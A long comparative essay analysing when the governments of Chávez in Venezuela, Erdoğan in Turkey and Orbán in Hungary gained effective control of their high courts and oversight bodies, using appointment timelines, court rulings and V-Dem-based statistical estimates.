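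In October 2003 the tribunal's Judicial Commission closed the First Administrative Contentious Court, which reviewed the legality of government agencies' actions, and dismissed its judges. The official reason was serious legal errors, but the court had issued several rulings against the government. The tribunal had itself resisted Chávez fourteen months earlier, when it sided with the accused officers in a famous case, but it now disciplined lower judges for resisting him in ordinary ones.

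Oversight bodies fell at different times:

| Body | What happened | Months after the start date |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, comptroller, ombudsman | The constituent assembly named new heads in December 1999, and the National Assembly replaced or confirmed them in December 2000 | 10, then 22 |
| Election council | The Constitutional Chamber appointed its members in August 2003, after the National Assembly failed to reach a two-thirds vote | 54 |
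| Central bank | A law of July 2005 made it hand "excess" reserves to a government development fund | 77 |

December 2000 is the better date for effective control of the first three offices. Dilia Parra, the ombudsman whom the constituent assembly had chosen, went to court to challenge the law on how the Assembly would fill these offices, and then lost her post. The new attorney general, Isaías Rodríguez, had been Chávez's vice president. These appointments later helped the government capture the tribunal, because the 2004 law gave the three officials power to suspend its judges.

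The date for the election council is less certain. Three of the five members appointed in 2003 were widely seen as sympathetic to the government, but the council eventually called the recall referendum. The central bank's loss of independence is the hardest to date. The 2005 law took away its control of part of the reserves but left it formally autonomous. In December 2007 voters rejected a constitutional reform that Chávez had proposed to end that autonomy, but the government could already spend money that the bank would once have kept.

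### The case for a purge

Chávez's government said it was cleaning up a corrupt and inefficient judiciary. Much of this complaint was true, and even critics of what followed, including Garoupa, accept that corruption scandals and large backlogs had ruined the courts' reputation by 1999. V-Dem's experts also saw corruption in judicial decisions. In the edition that Garoupa and colleagues use, they scored Venezuela at −1.6 from 1972 to 1996, on a scale where lower means more corrupt. The score for high court independence had also begun to fall before Chávez, from 1.24 in 1993 to 0.65 in 1994, so the old Supreme Court was already a weaker check when he took office.

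The government's handling of the vacancies counts against its case. A government that wanted honest judges had reason to finish the examinations and give the winners tenure. Venezuela's government stopped the examinations and left four in five judges without tenure, so they could lose their jobs over one unwelcome ruling. Corruption also got worse. Garoupa and colleagues estimate that Venezuela's corruption score ended up about 0.4 points below where it would otherwise have been, while bribery was declining in comparable countries.

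### Did capture happen in 1999 or 2004?

Scholars disagree about when the tribunal lost its independence. Garoupa and colleagues group earlier studies by the date they emphasize. One group, which includes the Venezuelan jurist Allan Brewer-Carías, stresses a law of 2000 that let Chávez rule by decree. Others, most recently Bennaim in 2020, point to the 2004 law because it combined insecure tenure with purging and packing. Bennaim also argues that the tribunal gave up even the appearance of independence between 2015 and 2017. Garoupa and colleagues argue that the worst damage came in 1999 and that the later reforms only entrenched it.

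Their evidence is a comparison of Venezuela with 17 other Ibero-American countries from 1960 to 2021. Their list of comparison countries has 18 names because it includes Nicaragua, which the text excludes as an ally of Chávez. The table gives the change in each V-Dem score under both methods, and a lower score is worse in every row.

| V-Dem score | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control |
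|---|---|---|
| High court independence | −3.65 | −2.6 |
| Government compliance with the high court | −3.36 | −2.6 |
| Lower court independence | −2.71 | −2.37 |
| Judicial accountability (whether judges face discipline for serious misconduct) | −2.43 | −2.95 |
| Judicial purges | −1.95 | −1.55 |
| Court packing | −1.72 | about −3 |
| Government attacks on the judiciary | −1.05 | −1.47 |
| Judicial corruption | −0.45 | −0.42 |
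| Judicial constraints index, from 0 to 1 | −0.83 | −0.6 |

The synthetic control figures for compliance and accountability show the gap at the end of the period, and the one for court packing shows the drop immediately after 1999. All the others are averages. Most of these effects are very large on V-Dem's scale, which usually runs from −5 to 5.

The estimates in the difference-in-differences column are probably too large. Venezuela's judicial constraints index was never above 0.79 before 1999, so even a fall to zero would have been smaller than the estimated 0.83. Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Chile and Argentina all spent part of the 1960s and 1970s under dictatorships and had become democracies by 1999, and difference-in-differences counts their improvement as part of Venezuela's decline. Synthetic control avoids much of this problem by giving weight only to countries that tracked Venezuela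 before 1999. For high court independence, 44 percent of the weight falls on Guatemala and 17 percent on Panama. For the judicial constraints index, the method matches Venezuela with a mixture of about three quarters Costa Rica and one quarter Equatorial Guinea, which is an odd combination because Equatorial Guinea is a long-standing dictatorship. The estimates held up when Garoupa and colleagues removed the most heavily weighted country from each comparison.

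In the placebo test, none of the 17 comparison countries showed a gap as large or as lasting. That is reassuring, but with 17 countries the lowest p-value the test can produce is 1 in 18, or about 6 percent. Drawing millions of random samples from the same countries does not add new countries to the comparison.

This evidence makes it very likely that something did lasting damage to Venezuela's courts from about 1999. It gives weaker support to the claim that 1999 mattered more than 2004, because averages over 1999 to 2021 can't divide the damage between the two years. Garoupa and colleagues describe the collapse as immediate in one place, but describe the loss of high court independence as "gradual yet consistent" in another. Their test for a break in the trend is also less clear than they suggest. They report a statistic for a break in 1999 and the largest statistic for a break in any year.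 These are the same for purges and accountability, so 1999 fits best. For high court independence, the statistic is 37 for 1999 and 285 for the best-fitting year, which they do not identify.

According to Sobreira, V-Dem's judicial constraints index fell from 0.64 in 1998 to 0.32 in 2000 and 0.16 in 2004. Two thirds of that drop had happened by 2000, when the tribunal was less than a year old and the 2004 law was four years away. This puts most of the fall in 1999 or 2000 and supports Garoupa and colleagues on timing. The index cannot be used to date capture, because the capture test uses only high court independence.

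The early fall in the scores is compatible with the 2002 ruling. The judicial constraints index also covers lower courts, where a purge of judges began in August 1999. Under V-Dem's rules, the high court that experts rated was the Constitutional Chamber, which was friendlier to Chávez than the judges who cleared the officers. Hindsight may also have lowered the early scores.

The dated events best support 2004 as the year Chávez gained control of the high court. The tribunal was not yet under his control when it cleared the men accused of overthrowing him, after he had threatened its judges. In 1999 he had only removed the obstacles to controlling it, by ending the old judges' tenure and giving his allies the appointments. Bennaim's later date describes a further stage, in which the tribunal actively worked for the government against an elected parliament.

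### Keeping control, and losing the man who had it

The government repeatedly had to renew its control of the tribunal. In 2010 it expected to lose its large majority in the coming parliamentary election, so it reissued the tribunal's law, which let it appoint judges before the new deputies arrived. In 2014 the Assembly chose twelve judges by simple majority, although the constitution required two thirds. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats. The outgoing Assembly, which had induced some judges to retire early, rushed to appoint 13 more before it left. Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez after his death in 2013, had inherited a court that could neutralize the new parliament. In 2022, after a further reform, the Assembly reappointed 60 percent of the judges, although the constitution limits them to a single twelve-year term.

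United States forces captured Maduro in January 2026, ending his rule, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. The tribunal is now going through its first contested renewal in many years. On 1 September the National Assembly enlarged the committee that screens candidates and, as Eljuri reported in *Asamblea Nacional sanciona Reforma Parcial de la Ley Orgánica del Tribunal Supremo* (2026), gave it a two-year term. La República's *Parlamento venezolano amplia comité para escoger magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026) describes the change as part of US-backed talks between the acting government and the opposition. As late as 22 August, Runrun.es' *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) accused the tribunal of breaking its own law in how it brought in substitute judges.

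The high court nominations committee has 11 deputies and 12 civil-society members, whom parliament approved unanimously, according to CiudadCCS's *AN juramenta a los 23 integrantes del Comité de Postulaciones del TSJ*. Giuseppe Alessandrello, a deputy from Chávez's movement, chairs it, and its members include at least one opposition deputy, Luis Florido. La Verdad's *Publican listado de postulados al Poder Judicial* (2026) counted 1,343 candidates. Challenges to them were due to begin on 21 November. La Verdad also reported a committee member as saying that the decision on which objections to admit would come between 5 and 13 December and that the shortlist should be ready around 17 December. The attorney general, comptroller and ombudsman then screen the candidates a second time before the Assembly makes the final choice, so the offices that Chávez's allies took over in 2000 will again help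 decide who sits on the high court.

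## Turkey from 2002: eight years to change the courts, fourteen to control them

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) formed its first government on 18 November 2002. It won the right to reshape Turkey's high court and the council that runs judges' careers in September 2010, but it did not have courts it could mostly rely on until the second half of 2016. Erdoğan became prime minister only on 14 March 2003, because a conviction for reciting a poem at a rally had kept him out of parliament. Counting from that date would shorten every figure below by four months.

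### A court one vote from closing the ruling party

When the AKP took office, the Constitutional Court had eleven full judges and four substitutes. The president of the republic appointed them all, mostly from shortlists that other senior courts and public bodies drew up. Until August 2007 the president was Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a secularist who had once headed the court. So although the AKP had a large majority in parliament, it had almost no say over who became a judge. Many of the judges regarded the party, which grew out of an Islamist movement, as a threat to the secular state.

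In May 2007 the court blocked the election of Abdullah Gül, the AKP's candidate for president, by ruling that two thirds of the deputies had to be present for the vote. The party called an early election, won 47 percent of the vote and made Gül president in August. In February 2008 parliament amended the constitution so that women could wear headscarves at universities. The court annulled the amendment on 5 June by nine votes to two, although the constitution let it review amendments only for errors of procedure.

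By then the chief prosecutor had asked the court to close the AKP for undermining secularism and to ban Erdoğan and 70 others from party politics. The threat was serious, since the court closed some 20 parties under the 1982 constitution. On 30 July 2008, 68 months after the start date, six of the eleven judges voted to close the AKP. Closure required seven votes, so the court halved the party's state funding instead.

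The AKP lacked the 367 seats it needed to amend the constitution alone, but 330 votes were enough to put an amendment to a referendum. In May 2010 it passed a package of amendments with 336 votes. On 12 September, 94 months after the start date, 58 percent of voters approved it.

### The two bodies that changed in 2010

| Body | Before the referendum | After the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | 11 judges and 4 substitutes; the president appointed all of them | 17 judges; the president appoints 14, mostly from shortlists, and parliament elects 3 |
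| Judicial council | 7 members: the justice minister, the ministry's top official and 5 senior judges whom the president picked from the top courts' shortlists | 22 members: the same two officials, 4 presidential appointees, 5 from the top courts, 1 from the Justice Academy and 10 whom ordinary judges and prosecutors elect |

Parliament could elect its three judges by a simple majority in the last round of voting, so the AKP could fill those seats without the opposition. The council arguably mattered more. The Turkey analyst Merve Tahiroglu describes it as one of the country's most powerful legal institutions because it decides the appointment, promotion, transfer and suspension of every judge and prosecutor.

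European bodies had reasons to welcome the change. Under the old system, the top courts nominated the council's members and the council chose the top courts' judges, so a small circle of senior judges in effect chose its own successors. The new council gave ordinary judges a vote, as some western European countries do. The package also let people apply directly to the Constitutional Court, from September 2012, over alleged violations of their basic rights by the state. The European Commission called the package a step in the right direction, though it objected that the minister still chaired the council. The Italian judge Luca Perilli (2021), in *Judicial Independence & Access to Justice*, still says the 2010 reforms strengthened judicial independence, and dates its rapid decline from December 2013.

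Garoupa and Spruk (2024), in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence*, instead treat the referendum as the start of the government's assault on the courts. The text of the amendments supports Perilli's view, but the first council election supports theirs. The drafters had limited each judge to one vote, which would have let minority groups win some seats. In July 2010 the old Constitutional Court struck out that limit, so judges could vote for a full slate of candidates. In October a list that the justice ministry favored won all ten seats. Garoupa and Spruk cite research that describes intimidation during the vote. The secularist judges had tried to weaken the AKP's package, but their ruling on the vote limit probably helped the ministry win the council.

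In February 2011, after a law enlarged the two top appeal courts, the council named more than 200 new judges to them in one round. These courts are the Court of Cassation, which hears final appeals in civil and criminal cases, and the Council of State, which hears administrative ones.

The Constitutional Court changed more slowly. Its four substitutes became full judges, so only two seats were new, and parliament filled both in October 2010. Counting Gül's appointments since 2007, the ruling side had by then chosen seven of the 17 judges. It had chosen nine, a majority, by early 2012, about 110 months after the start date. The referendum that made this majority possible was in 2010.

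### Judges who were loyal to someone else

Many of the judges who rose after 2010 belonged to or sympathized with the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher who lived in Pennsylvania. Gülen's followers ran schools, newspapers and charities, and over several decades many of them had joined the police and the judiciary. The AKP had few lawyers of its own senior enough for the top posts, while the movement had many. The party and the movement also both wanted to weaken the army and the secular establishment. Nobody knows how many judges were followers, because members did not declare themselves and the government later had reason to exaggerate their number.

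The alliance broke down publicly on 17 December 2013, 133 months after the start date, when police detained the sons of three ministers and the head of a state-owned bank in a corruption investigation. Erdoğan called the investigation an attempted coup by Gülen's followers in the judiciary. Garoupa and Spruk recount that the government removed or reassigned hundreds of judges and prosecutors. New prosecutors dropped the cases the following year.

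The majority date is based on who made the appointments, and the AKP's appointments came from a coalition of two networks. As long as both wanted the same rulings, nobody could tell which network a judge would follow. The government found out only when some of the prosecutors it had promoted began to investigate ministers' families. Chávez had a similar problem when Luis Miquilena broke with him, but Miquilena was one politician who influenced some of 20 judges. Gülen's followers held posts throughout the Turkish courts and police, so the government could not solve its problem by adding seats to one court.

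The government's first response was a law of February 2014 that moved many of the council's powers to the justice minister and ended the jobs of the council's staff. The Constitutional Court annulled the most important parts on 10 April, 137 months after the start date. But its annulments are not retroactive, and the minister had already replaced the staff. That month the court also ordered an end to a government block on Twitter, and Erdoğan said publicly that he did not respect the ruling.

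In October 2014, a list supported by the government won most of the ten council seats that judges and prosecutors fill by election. The council has acted with the government since then, so its effective control date is October 2014, 143 months after the start date. In April 2015, two judges ordered the release of a media executive and police officers with alleged links to Gülen. The council suspended both judges within days, and they were soon jailed.

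The Constitutional Court resisted the government for longer. In July 2015 it annulled a law that would have closed private tutoring schools, many of which Gülen's followers ran. In February 2016 it ruled that the state had violated the rights of Can Dündar and Erdem Gül, two journalists whom another court had jailed after they reported on arms shipments to Syria. Erdoğan said he would neither obey nor respect that ruling. Both cases mattered greatly to the government, and it lost them four years after its appointees became a majority on the court.

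The appointments did make the court friendlier to the government on average. In a Sabancı University thesis on the judges' votes, Sener found that they were significantly less likely to vote to annul a law between 2010 and 2016 than between 2002 and 2010. This is consistent with the government's big defeats, since it could win more ordinary cases and still lose some of the most important ones. The drop does not show that the new judges took orders. The old bench had been unusually hostile to the AKP, and judges who sincerely shared more of the party's views would also have annulled fewer of its laws.

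### July 2016

On 15 July 2016 part of the army tried to seize power, and more than 240 people died. The government blamed Gülen, who denied any part in it. On 16 July, 164 months after the start date, the council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. It could not have investigated that many people overnight, so it must have worked from existing lists.

Parliament had also begun to clear out the top appeal courts before the coup attempt. On 1 July it passed a law ending the terms of nearly all judges at the Court of Cassation and the Council of State, and the judicial council refilled both courts later that month. It was the second time in under six years that the judicial council had chosen a large share of their judges, and this time it did not have to share the choice with Gülen's followers. Garoupa and Spruk estimate that the purge after the coup attempt removed more than a quarter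 of the country's judges and prosecutors.

Police also detained two members of the Constitutional Court, Alparslan Altan and Erdal Tercan. Their colleagues unanimously dismissed both on 4 August, relying largely on a belief, which they said they had formed over time, that the two had ties to Gülen's movement. Gül had appointed Altan in 2010 and Tercan in 2011, so both had counted towards the AKP's majority. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that Altan's detention was unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Defiance of European Court Judgments and Erosion of Judicial Independence* (2025) lists that ruling among those Turkey has not implemented.

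On 12 October 2016, 167 months after the start date, the remaining judges gave up the court's most important power by ruling that they could not review emergency decrees at all. The government was governing by such decrees and using them to dismiss tens of thousands of public employees, and the main opposition party had asked the court to review some of them. In 1991 the court had held that it could at least check whether a decree really dealt with the emergency. The new ruling was defensible, since the constitution bars challenges to such decrees, but the earlier judges had found a way to review them under the same text.

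Gençkaya and Gençkaya note in *Does Turkish-Style Presidentialism Trigger De-Parliamentarization in Türkiye?* that the state of emergency lasted two years. The next referendum took place during it, on 16 April 2017, and about 51 percent of voters approved a presidential system. The council shrank to 13 members, of whom the president appoints four and parliament elects seven. The justice minister and a deputy minister fill the other two seats, and judges no longer elect any members. The government had already controlled the council for two and a half years, and the change made that control permanent by removing the need to win elections among judges.

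### The oversight bodies

| Body | What happened | Months after the start date |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators of sectors such as energy and telecoms | A government decree of August 2011 gave ministers the power to supervise everything they do | 105 |
| Court of Accounts, the state auditor | A law of July 2012 narrowed its audits, and that autumn parliament did not receive its reports on public bodies | 116 |
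| Supreme Election Board | On the day of the 2017 referendum it accepted ballots without the official stamp that the law required | 173 |
| Central bank | Erdoğan dismissed governors in July 2019, November 2020 and March 2021 | 200, 216 and 220 |

The regulators lost their legal independence from ministers before the AKP had a majority on the Constitutional Court. The decree shows when ministers gained the power to interfere, but it is harder to establish how often they used it.

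The Constitutional Court annulled the limits on the auditor in December 2012, so 2012 is too early a date for effective control. The ombudsman, an office created by the 2010 amendments, later showed weakness. In 2022 SGI's *Executive Accountability*, an assessment by a project that rates governments, found that the office did not react to widespread violations of rights.

The election board shows how control of one body can bring control of another. Its eleven members are judges whom the Court of Cassation and the Council of State choose from their own ranks, and the judicial council had just refilled both courts. The board ruled on the unstamped ballots while counting was under way, and the winning margin was under three percentage points. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* describes the board as under the ruling party's control. That control had limits. In May 2019 the board annulled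 a narrow victory by the opposition candidate for mayor of Istanbul, Ekrem İmamoğlu, but it accepted the result when he won the rerun by about 800,000 votes.

The central bank kept some independence longest. After the 2018 switch to a presidential system, Erdoğan could appoint and dismiss its governors on his own. He wanted lower interest rates, and in March 2021 he removed the governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised its main rate to 19 percent. That month is a better date for effective control than 2019, when Erdoğan first dismissed a governor, because Ağbal had still been able to raise rates for four months.

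V-Dem's index of legislative constraints, which includes its indicator for auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen, fits the later dates. According to TheGlobalEconomy.com's page *Turkey*, the index reached 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 2017, its lowest value since 1960, and had barely recovered by 2024, at 0.167.

### What V-Dem's experts recorded

The high court's scores rose during the AKP's first years in office. Garoupa and Spruk took these figures from V-Dem's 2022 release. The first two columns use a scale that usually runs from −5 to 5.

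| Year | High court independence | Government compliance with the high court | Judicial constraints index, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| 2005 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 0.86 |
| 2009 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 0.86 |

In 2009, the experts rated the high court as more independent than it had been before Erdoğan. The judges had just annulled a constitutional amendment and nearly closed the ruling party, and the government had obeyed.

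Garoupa and Spruk estimated the effect of the 2010 referendum with the synthetic control method, which compares Turkey with a weighted mixture of other countries. They drew the mixture from 15 countries and territories that they class as Mediterranean, including Mauritania and the West Bank. Several of their tests use 2011 as the starting year instead of 2010. The table gives the gap between Turkey and the mixture, first by their main method and then by a variant that allows negative weights. The p-values come from another variant, which matches the countries on their most recent scores.

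| V-Dem score | Gap, main method | Average gap, negative weights allowed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial purges | −2.87 | −1.97 | 0.011 |
| Compliance with the high court | −2.6 | −2.13 | 0.036 |
| Court packing | −2.18 | −2.62 | 0.017 |
| High court independence | −1.20 | −1.16 | 0.154 |
| Judicial constraints index, 0 to 1 | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.052 |
| Judicial accountability | no clear effect | −1.04 | 0.083 |

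The evidence is strongest for purges, packing and compliance, and weakest for judicial accountability, the only score for which the main method showed no effect. The gap is moderately large for high court independence, which the score-date tests use. That gap was not statistically significant in the first few years after the referendum and became clearer gradually. The smallest p-values are also somewhat suspect, because a simple placebo test with 15 comparison countries can't produce one below about 0.06.

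Garoupa and Spruk argue that 2010 was the decisive year. When they moved the intervention date back to 2002, no gap opened until after the 2010 referendum, so the AKP's election did not by itself lower the scores. When they moved it forward to 2017, they found no new break and concluded that the second referendum had no measurable effect of its own. This result is weak because the synthetic country tracked Turkey poorly between 2011 and 2017. They did not test 2013 or 2016, so every gap in the table includes the effects of the 2014 law and the mass dismissals, which the 2010 referendum made easier but not inevitable. They also call the damage irreversible, but they cannot establish that with data that end in 2021 or 2023.

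Garoupa and Spruk's tests of the scores put the break in high court independence in 2011, about one year after the referendum and five years before the purge. That is the best available date for the fall, though it may be slightly early because the gap widened gradually and hindsight can lower early scores. The capture test is harder to apply because Garoupa and Spruk do not report the 0 to 4 version of the score. Turkey's score was 1.2 below that of a synthetic country, which stood at about 1.7. If the synthetic score stayed level, Turkey averaged roughly 0.5 in the years after 2010. That is still above V-Dem's average for all countries and years, which suggests that the experts saw a court that had lost much of its independence but had not become a rubber stamp.

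V-Dem's broader rule of law index fell further, from 0.741 in 2002 to 0.138 in 2018, and was 0.180 in 2024, according to *Turkey’s rule of law index plummets to historic lows* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group of exiled Turkish journalists. Judicial independence accounts for only a quarter of that index, but the low after 2016 fits the view that the purge changed the courts' behavior more than the referendum did.

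### A high court that other courts ignore

By 2023 all 15 judges of the Constitutional Court (the abolition of military courts had removed two seats) had been chosen by Gül, Erdoğan or an AKP-led parliament. They still ruled against the government's position in cases it cared about. The clearest example is the case of Can Atalay, a lawyer serving 18 years over the 2013 Gezi Park protests, which grew from a dispute over an Istanbul park into mass demonstrations against Erdoğan. Atalay won a seat in parliament in May 2023, and that autumn the Constitutional Court ruled that he should go free. The Court of Cassation refused to follow the ruling. It also filed a criminal complaint against the Constitutional Court judges who had voted for his release, as Newsday's *Clash between constitutional and appeals courts raises concerns over rule of law* reported. Parliament took away his seat in January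 2024.

On 17 November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to free Atalay at once and to make sure that authorities carry out Constitutional Court rulings, according to Bianet's *ECtHR* (2026). The judgment is not yet final. Bianet's *Can Atalay* (2026) reported that four days later Atalay was still in prison and asking how many more rulings it would take. By then the Constitutional Court had found violations in his case three times.

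Tayfun Kahraman, a city planner sentenced to 18 years in the same trial, is in a similar position. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court warns of ‘chaos’ over refusal to retry Gezi defendant* (2026) describes his case. The Constitutional Court ordered a retrial in July 2025, but an Istanbul court refused, accusing the Constitutional Court of acting as an appeal court. The Constitutional Court ruled for Kahraman again in April 2026 and published its reasons in October, warning that such refusals would "inevitably plunge the legal system into chaos." Similarly, the Council of State holds that lower administrative courts need not follow the Constitutional Court's findings of rights violations, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s judicial crisis deepens as Council of State defies Constitutional Court*.

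In each of these cases, other judges refused to comply with the Constitutional Court, so ministers did not have to defy it themselves. The government controls the judicial council, which controls those judges' careers, so they risk more by obeying the court than by ignoring it.

Turkey's effective control date therefore depends on whether we measure the whole judiciary or only the Constitutional Court. For the judiciary as a whole, the best date is between July and October 2016, 164 to 167 months after the start date. By then the government controlled the council, had replaced thousands of judges and could issue decrees without review. The Constitutional Court counts as controlled only when it stops ruling against the government, and after 24 years it has not. It still rules against the state in less famous cases too. Bianet's *Constitutional Court finds rights violation in Van’s recurring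 protest bans* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the court found a violation in a series of 18 consecutive bans on demonstrations in the city of Van, although the bans dated from 2019.

The court has mostly ruled against the applicants in the cases with the highest stakes. In December 2020 it rejected a complaint from Osman Kavala, a businessman whose release the European Court had ordered, by eight votes to seven. On 26 November 2026 it found no violation in the long pretrial detention of İmamoğlu, by then Erdoğan's strongest rival, who has been in custody since March 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish top court rejects İmamoğlu’s appeal against arrest* reported that the reasons would follow, so it is too early to judge the strength of the decision's legal basis.

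## Hungary from 2010: three years with a constitutional majority, and the reversal of 2026

Viktor Orbán became prime minister of Hungary for the second time on 29 May 2010. His party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally held two thirds of the seats in a single-chamber parliament, so they could amend or replace the constitution without a referendum, an advantage that neither Chávez nor Erdoğan had at the start. Even so, judges chosen by the two parties alone did not become a majority of the Constitutional Court until 3 April 2013, just over 34 months after Orbán took office. In April 2026 another party won two thirds of the seats and used the same power to remove the head of that court in under four months.

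### Who picks the judges, and what they may decide

In May 2010 the court had eleven seats, two of them empty. Parliament elected judges by a two-thirds vote, but only from candidates nominated by a special committee. Each party in parliament had one member on that committee, so Fidesz had enough votes to elect a judge but could not nominate one alone. On 5 July, 37 days after the start date, parliament amended the constitution to give the parties committee seats in proportion to their size. That month it filled the vacancies with István Stumpf, who had run the prime minister's office in Orbán's first government, and Mihály Bihari, a former president of the court.

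The first big conflict was over a 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees, which the government had also applied to payments made earlier that year. The court annulled the tax on 26 October 2010. Three weeks later parliament amended the constitution so that the court could review budget and tax laws only on a few grounds, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. It also passed the tax again and extended it further into the past. In May 2011 the court used one of the remaining grounds, ruling that taxing income from earlier years in this way violated human dignity.

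The limit on the court's jurisdiction nevertheless lasted for more than fifteen years. It removed most economic policy from the court's review when Orbán had chosen only two of the ten judges then sitting on the eleven-seat court.

### A new constitution and four more seats

On 18 April 2011, five weeks after receiving the draft, parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the debate. The new text took effect on 1 January 2012, but the government enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 before then. Parliament elected five new judges in the summer of 2011, and they took their seats on 1 September, 15 months after the start date. One of them, István Balsai, was a sitting Fidesz deputy. Parliament also began choosing the court's president, whom the judges had previously chosen. Verfassungsblog (2024) calls this change an invention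 of Fidesz.

The Fundamental Law also changed who could bring a case. Until 2012 anyone in Hungary could ask the court to review a law, whether or not it affected them. After that, a general challenge to a law already in force had to come from the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the deputies. The opposition could reach a quarter only if the Socialists and the far-right party Jobbik signed together, which they were unlikely to do. Individuals could still complain that a law or a judgment had violated their own rights.

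For a while the court kept ruling against the government anyway. In December 2011 it annulled parts of the new media law. In July 2012 it struck down the lower retirement age for ordinary judges, and in November a law that allowed punishing people for living on the street. On 28 December it annulled much of a package called the Transitional Provisions, through which the government had tried to add permanent rules to the constitution without putting them in its text. On 4 January 2013 it struck down a rule that voters must register before each election. Many of these cases came from the ombudsman, Máté Szabó, whom the previous parliament had elected.

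Parliament responded by passing the Fourth Amendment on 11 March 2013, ten weeks after the December ruling. The amendment wrote several of the annulled rules into the constitution itself, among them the power to punish rough sleeping. It barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments, so the judges could check only whether parliament had followed the right procedure. It also repealed all rulings from before 2012, two decades of case law. The court softened the repeal in June 2013 by saying that it could still use its old reasoning where the old and new constitutions had similar wording, provided it explained why.

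While the amendment was going through parliament, two judges reached the age limit of 70. László Salamon, a Christian Democratic deputy who had led the committee preparing the new constitution, took Bihari's place in February. Imre Juhász took the other seat on 3 April, according to the Constitutional Court of Hungary's *New President of the Constitutional Court elected*. He was the eighth judge on the 15-member court whom the ruling side had chosen alone, so its appointees became a majority on that date.

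### How the judges voted

The majority was thin. It included Stumpf, who had a long history with Orbán but became one of the more frequent dissenters on the court. Without him, the government's nominees had seven votes and needed at least one more from a judge appointed before them. Appointment records are therefore not enough to establish that the government controlled the court from April 2013.

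In 2015 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and two other rights organizations published an analysis of 23 cases from 2011 to 2014 in which the government had a clear stake. The government lost most of the cases decided before its nominees formed a majority on the court, and won about three quarters of those decided afterwards. The constitutional lawyer Zoltán Szente studied roughly the same years and found that judges in politically charged cases tended to vote with the side that had nominated them.

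Both results fit an effective control date close to the majority date. However, the rights organizations that chose which cases counted as important opposed the government's changes, and with only 23 cases, reclassifying two or three would noticeably change the percentages. Szabó's term also ended in September 2013, and his successor, László Székely, challenged far fewer laws, which must explain some of the decline in government defeats.

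The court's first real test after the majority date supports the early date. On 21 May 2013 the court refused to examine the content of the Fourth Amendment, which the ombudsman had asked it to strike down. The refusal was defensible, since the amendment had taken away that power and earlier benches had hesitated to review amendments. Later in the decade the court became more useful to the government. In November 2016 an amendment against the resettlement of refugees failed in parliament by two votes. Within weeks the court held that Hungary's "constitutional identity" could limit the effect of EU law, which gave Orbán much of what he wanted from the amendment. In 2018 the court suspended cases on two of his most contested laws, one on foreign-funded organizations and one aimed at the Central European University in Budapest, to wait for the EU's top court to rule.

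The government's side still sometimes lost in court. In March 2016 the court struck down a law that would have hidden the finances of foundations set up by the central bank. But President János Áder, a co-founder of Fidesz, had sent the law to the court, so it was hardly a priority for the whole leadership.

The best single date for effective control is April 2013, 34 months after the start date. A stricter test could put it in November 2014, at 54 months, when three more appointments had raised the ruling side's share to 11 of 15 and one or two defectors no longer mattered.

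There is also an argument for a much earlier date. Between October 2010 and March 2013 the government lost repeatedly in court, but it could cancel a defeat by changing the constitution, which took three weeks in one case and ten in another. The court was still a check in those years. It forced the government to act in public and to use votes and time, and it led the government to abandon its voter registration plan for good. Both those weeks and the 34 months are relevant to the question of how long a court could delay a government with two thirds of the seats.

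### Ordinary courts, and judgments that came too late

The government made three important changes to other institutions on 1 January 2012, 19 months after the start date. European courts ruled against all three changes.

| What the government did | European ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62 | Court of Justice of the EU, 6 November 2012 | 10 months |
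| Ended the data protection commissioner's six-year term early | Court of Justice of the EU, 8 April 2014 | 27 months |
| Ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka | European Court of Human Rights, final judgment of 23 June 2016 | 53 months |

The lower retirement age forced out nearly 300 judges, roughly one in ten, many of whom headed courts or panels. In March 2013 parliament passed a law that let them return or take compensation, but by then other people held most of the senior posts, and only a minority went back.

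Baka had served 17 years as a judge in Strasbourg before parliament elected him to lead the Supreme Court in 2009. He criticized the government's plans for the courts, including the retirement age. Parliament then renamed the court the Kúria and required its president to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. This excluded Baka because his years in Strasbourg did not count. The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression and his right to take the matter to a court. It awarded him money but did not return him to office.

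Also in January 2012, Tünde Handó, the wife of a prominent Fidesz politician who had helped write the constitution, became head of a new National Office for the Judiciary. She had the main say in who ran the courts and, at first, could also transfer cases from one court to another. She left at the end of 2019 to become a Constitutional Court judge.

The government controlled the courts' administration but not every judge. In 2019 a Budapest judge, Csaba Vasvári, asked the EU's top court whether Hungarian courts were still independent enough. The Kúria declared his question unlawful at the prosecutor general's request, but in 2021 the EU court ruled that the Kúria had no right to do so. By then András Zsolt Varga was the Kúria's president, having taken office on 1 January 2021, 127 months after the start date. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*,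 write that he was appointed without meaningful experience as a judge, through tailor-made legislation and against the clear opposition of the judiciary. The three are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, but the judges' own council did vote overwhelmingly against him.

There is no clear date when the government gained effective control of the ordinary courts. It took over their administration after 19 months and chose the head of the highest court after more than ten years, while individual judges still ruled against it.

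### The oversight bodies

Most of the bodies that check the government through audits, prosecutions and licences lost their independence much faster than the Constitutional Court did, several of them within eight months.

| Body | What happened | Months after the start date |
|---|---|---|
| State Audit Office | In July 2010 László Domokos, until then a Fidesz deputy, became president for twelve years | 1 |
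| Media Council | In October 2010 parliament filled all five seats with Fidesz nominees for nine years | 4 |
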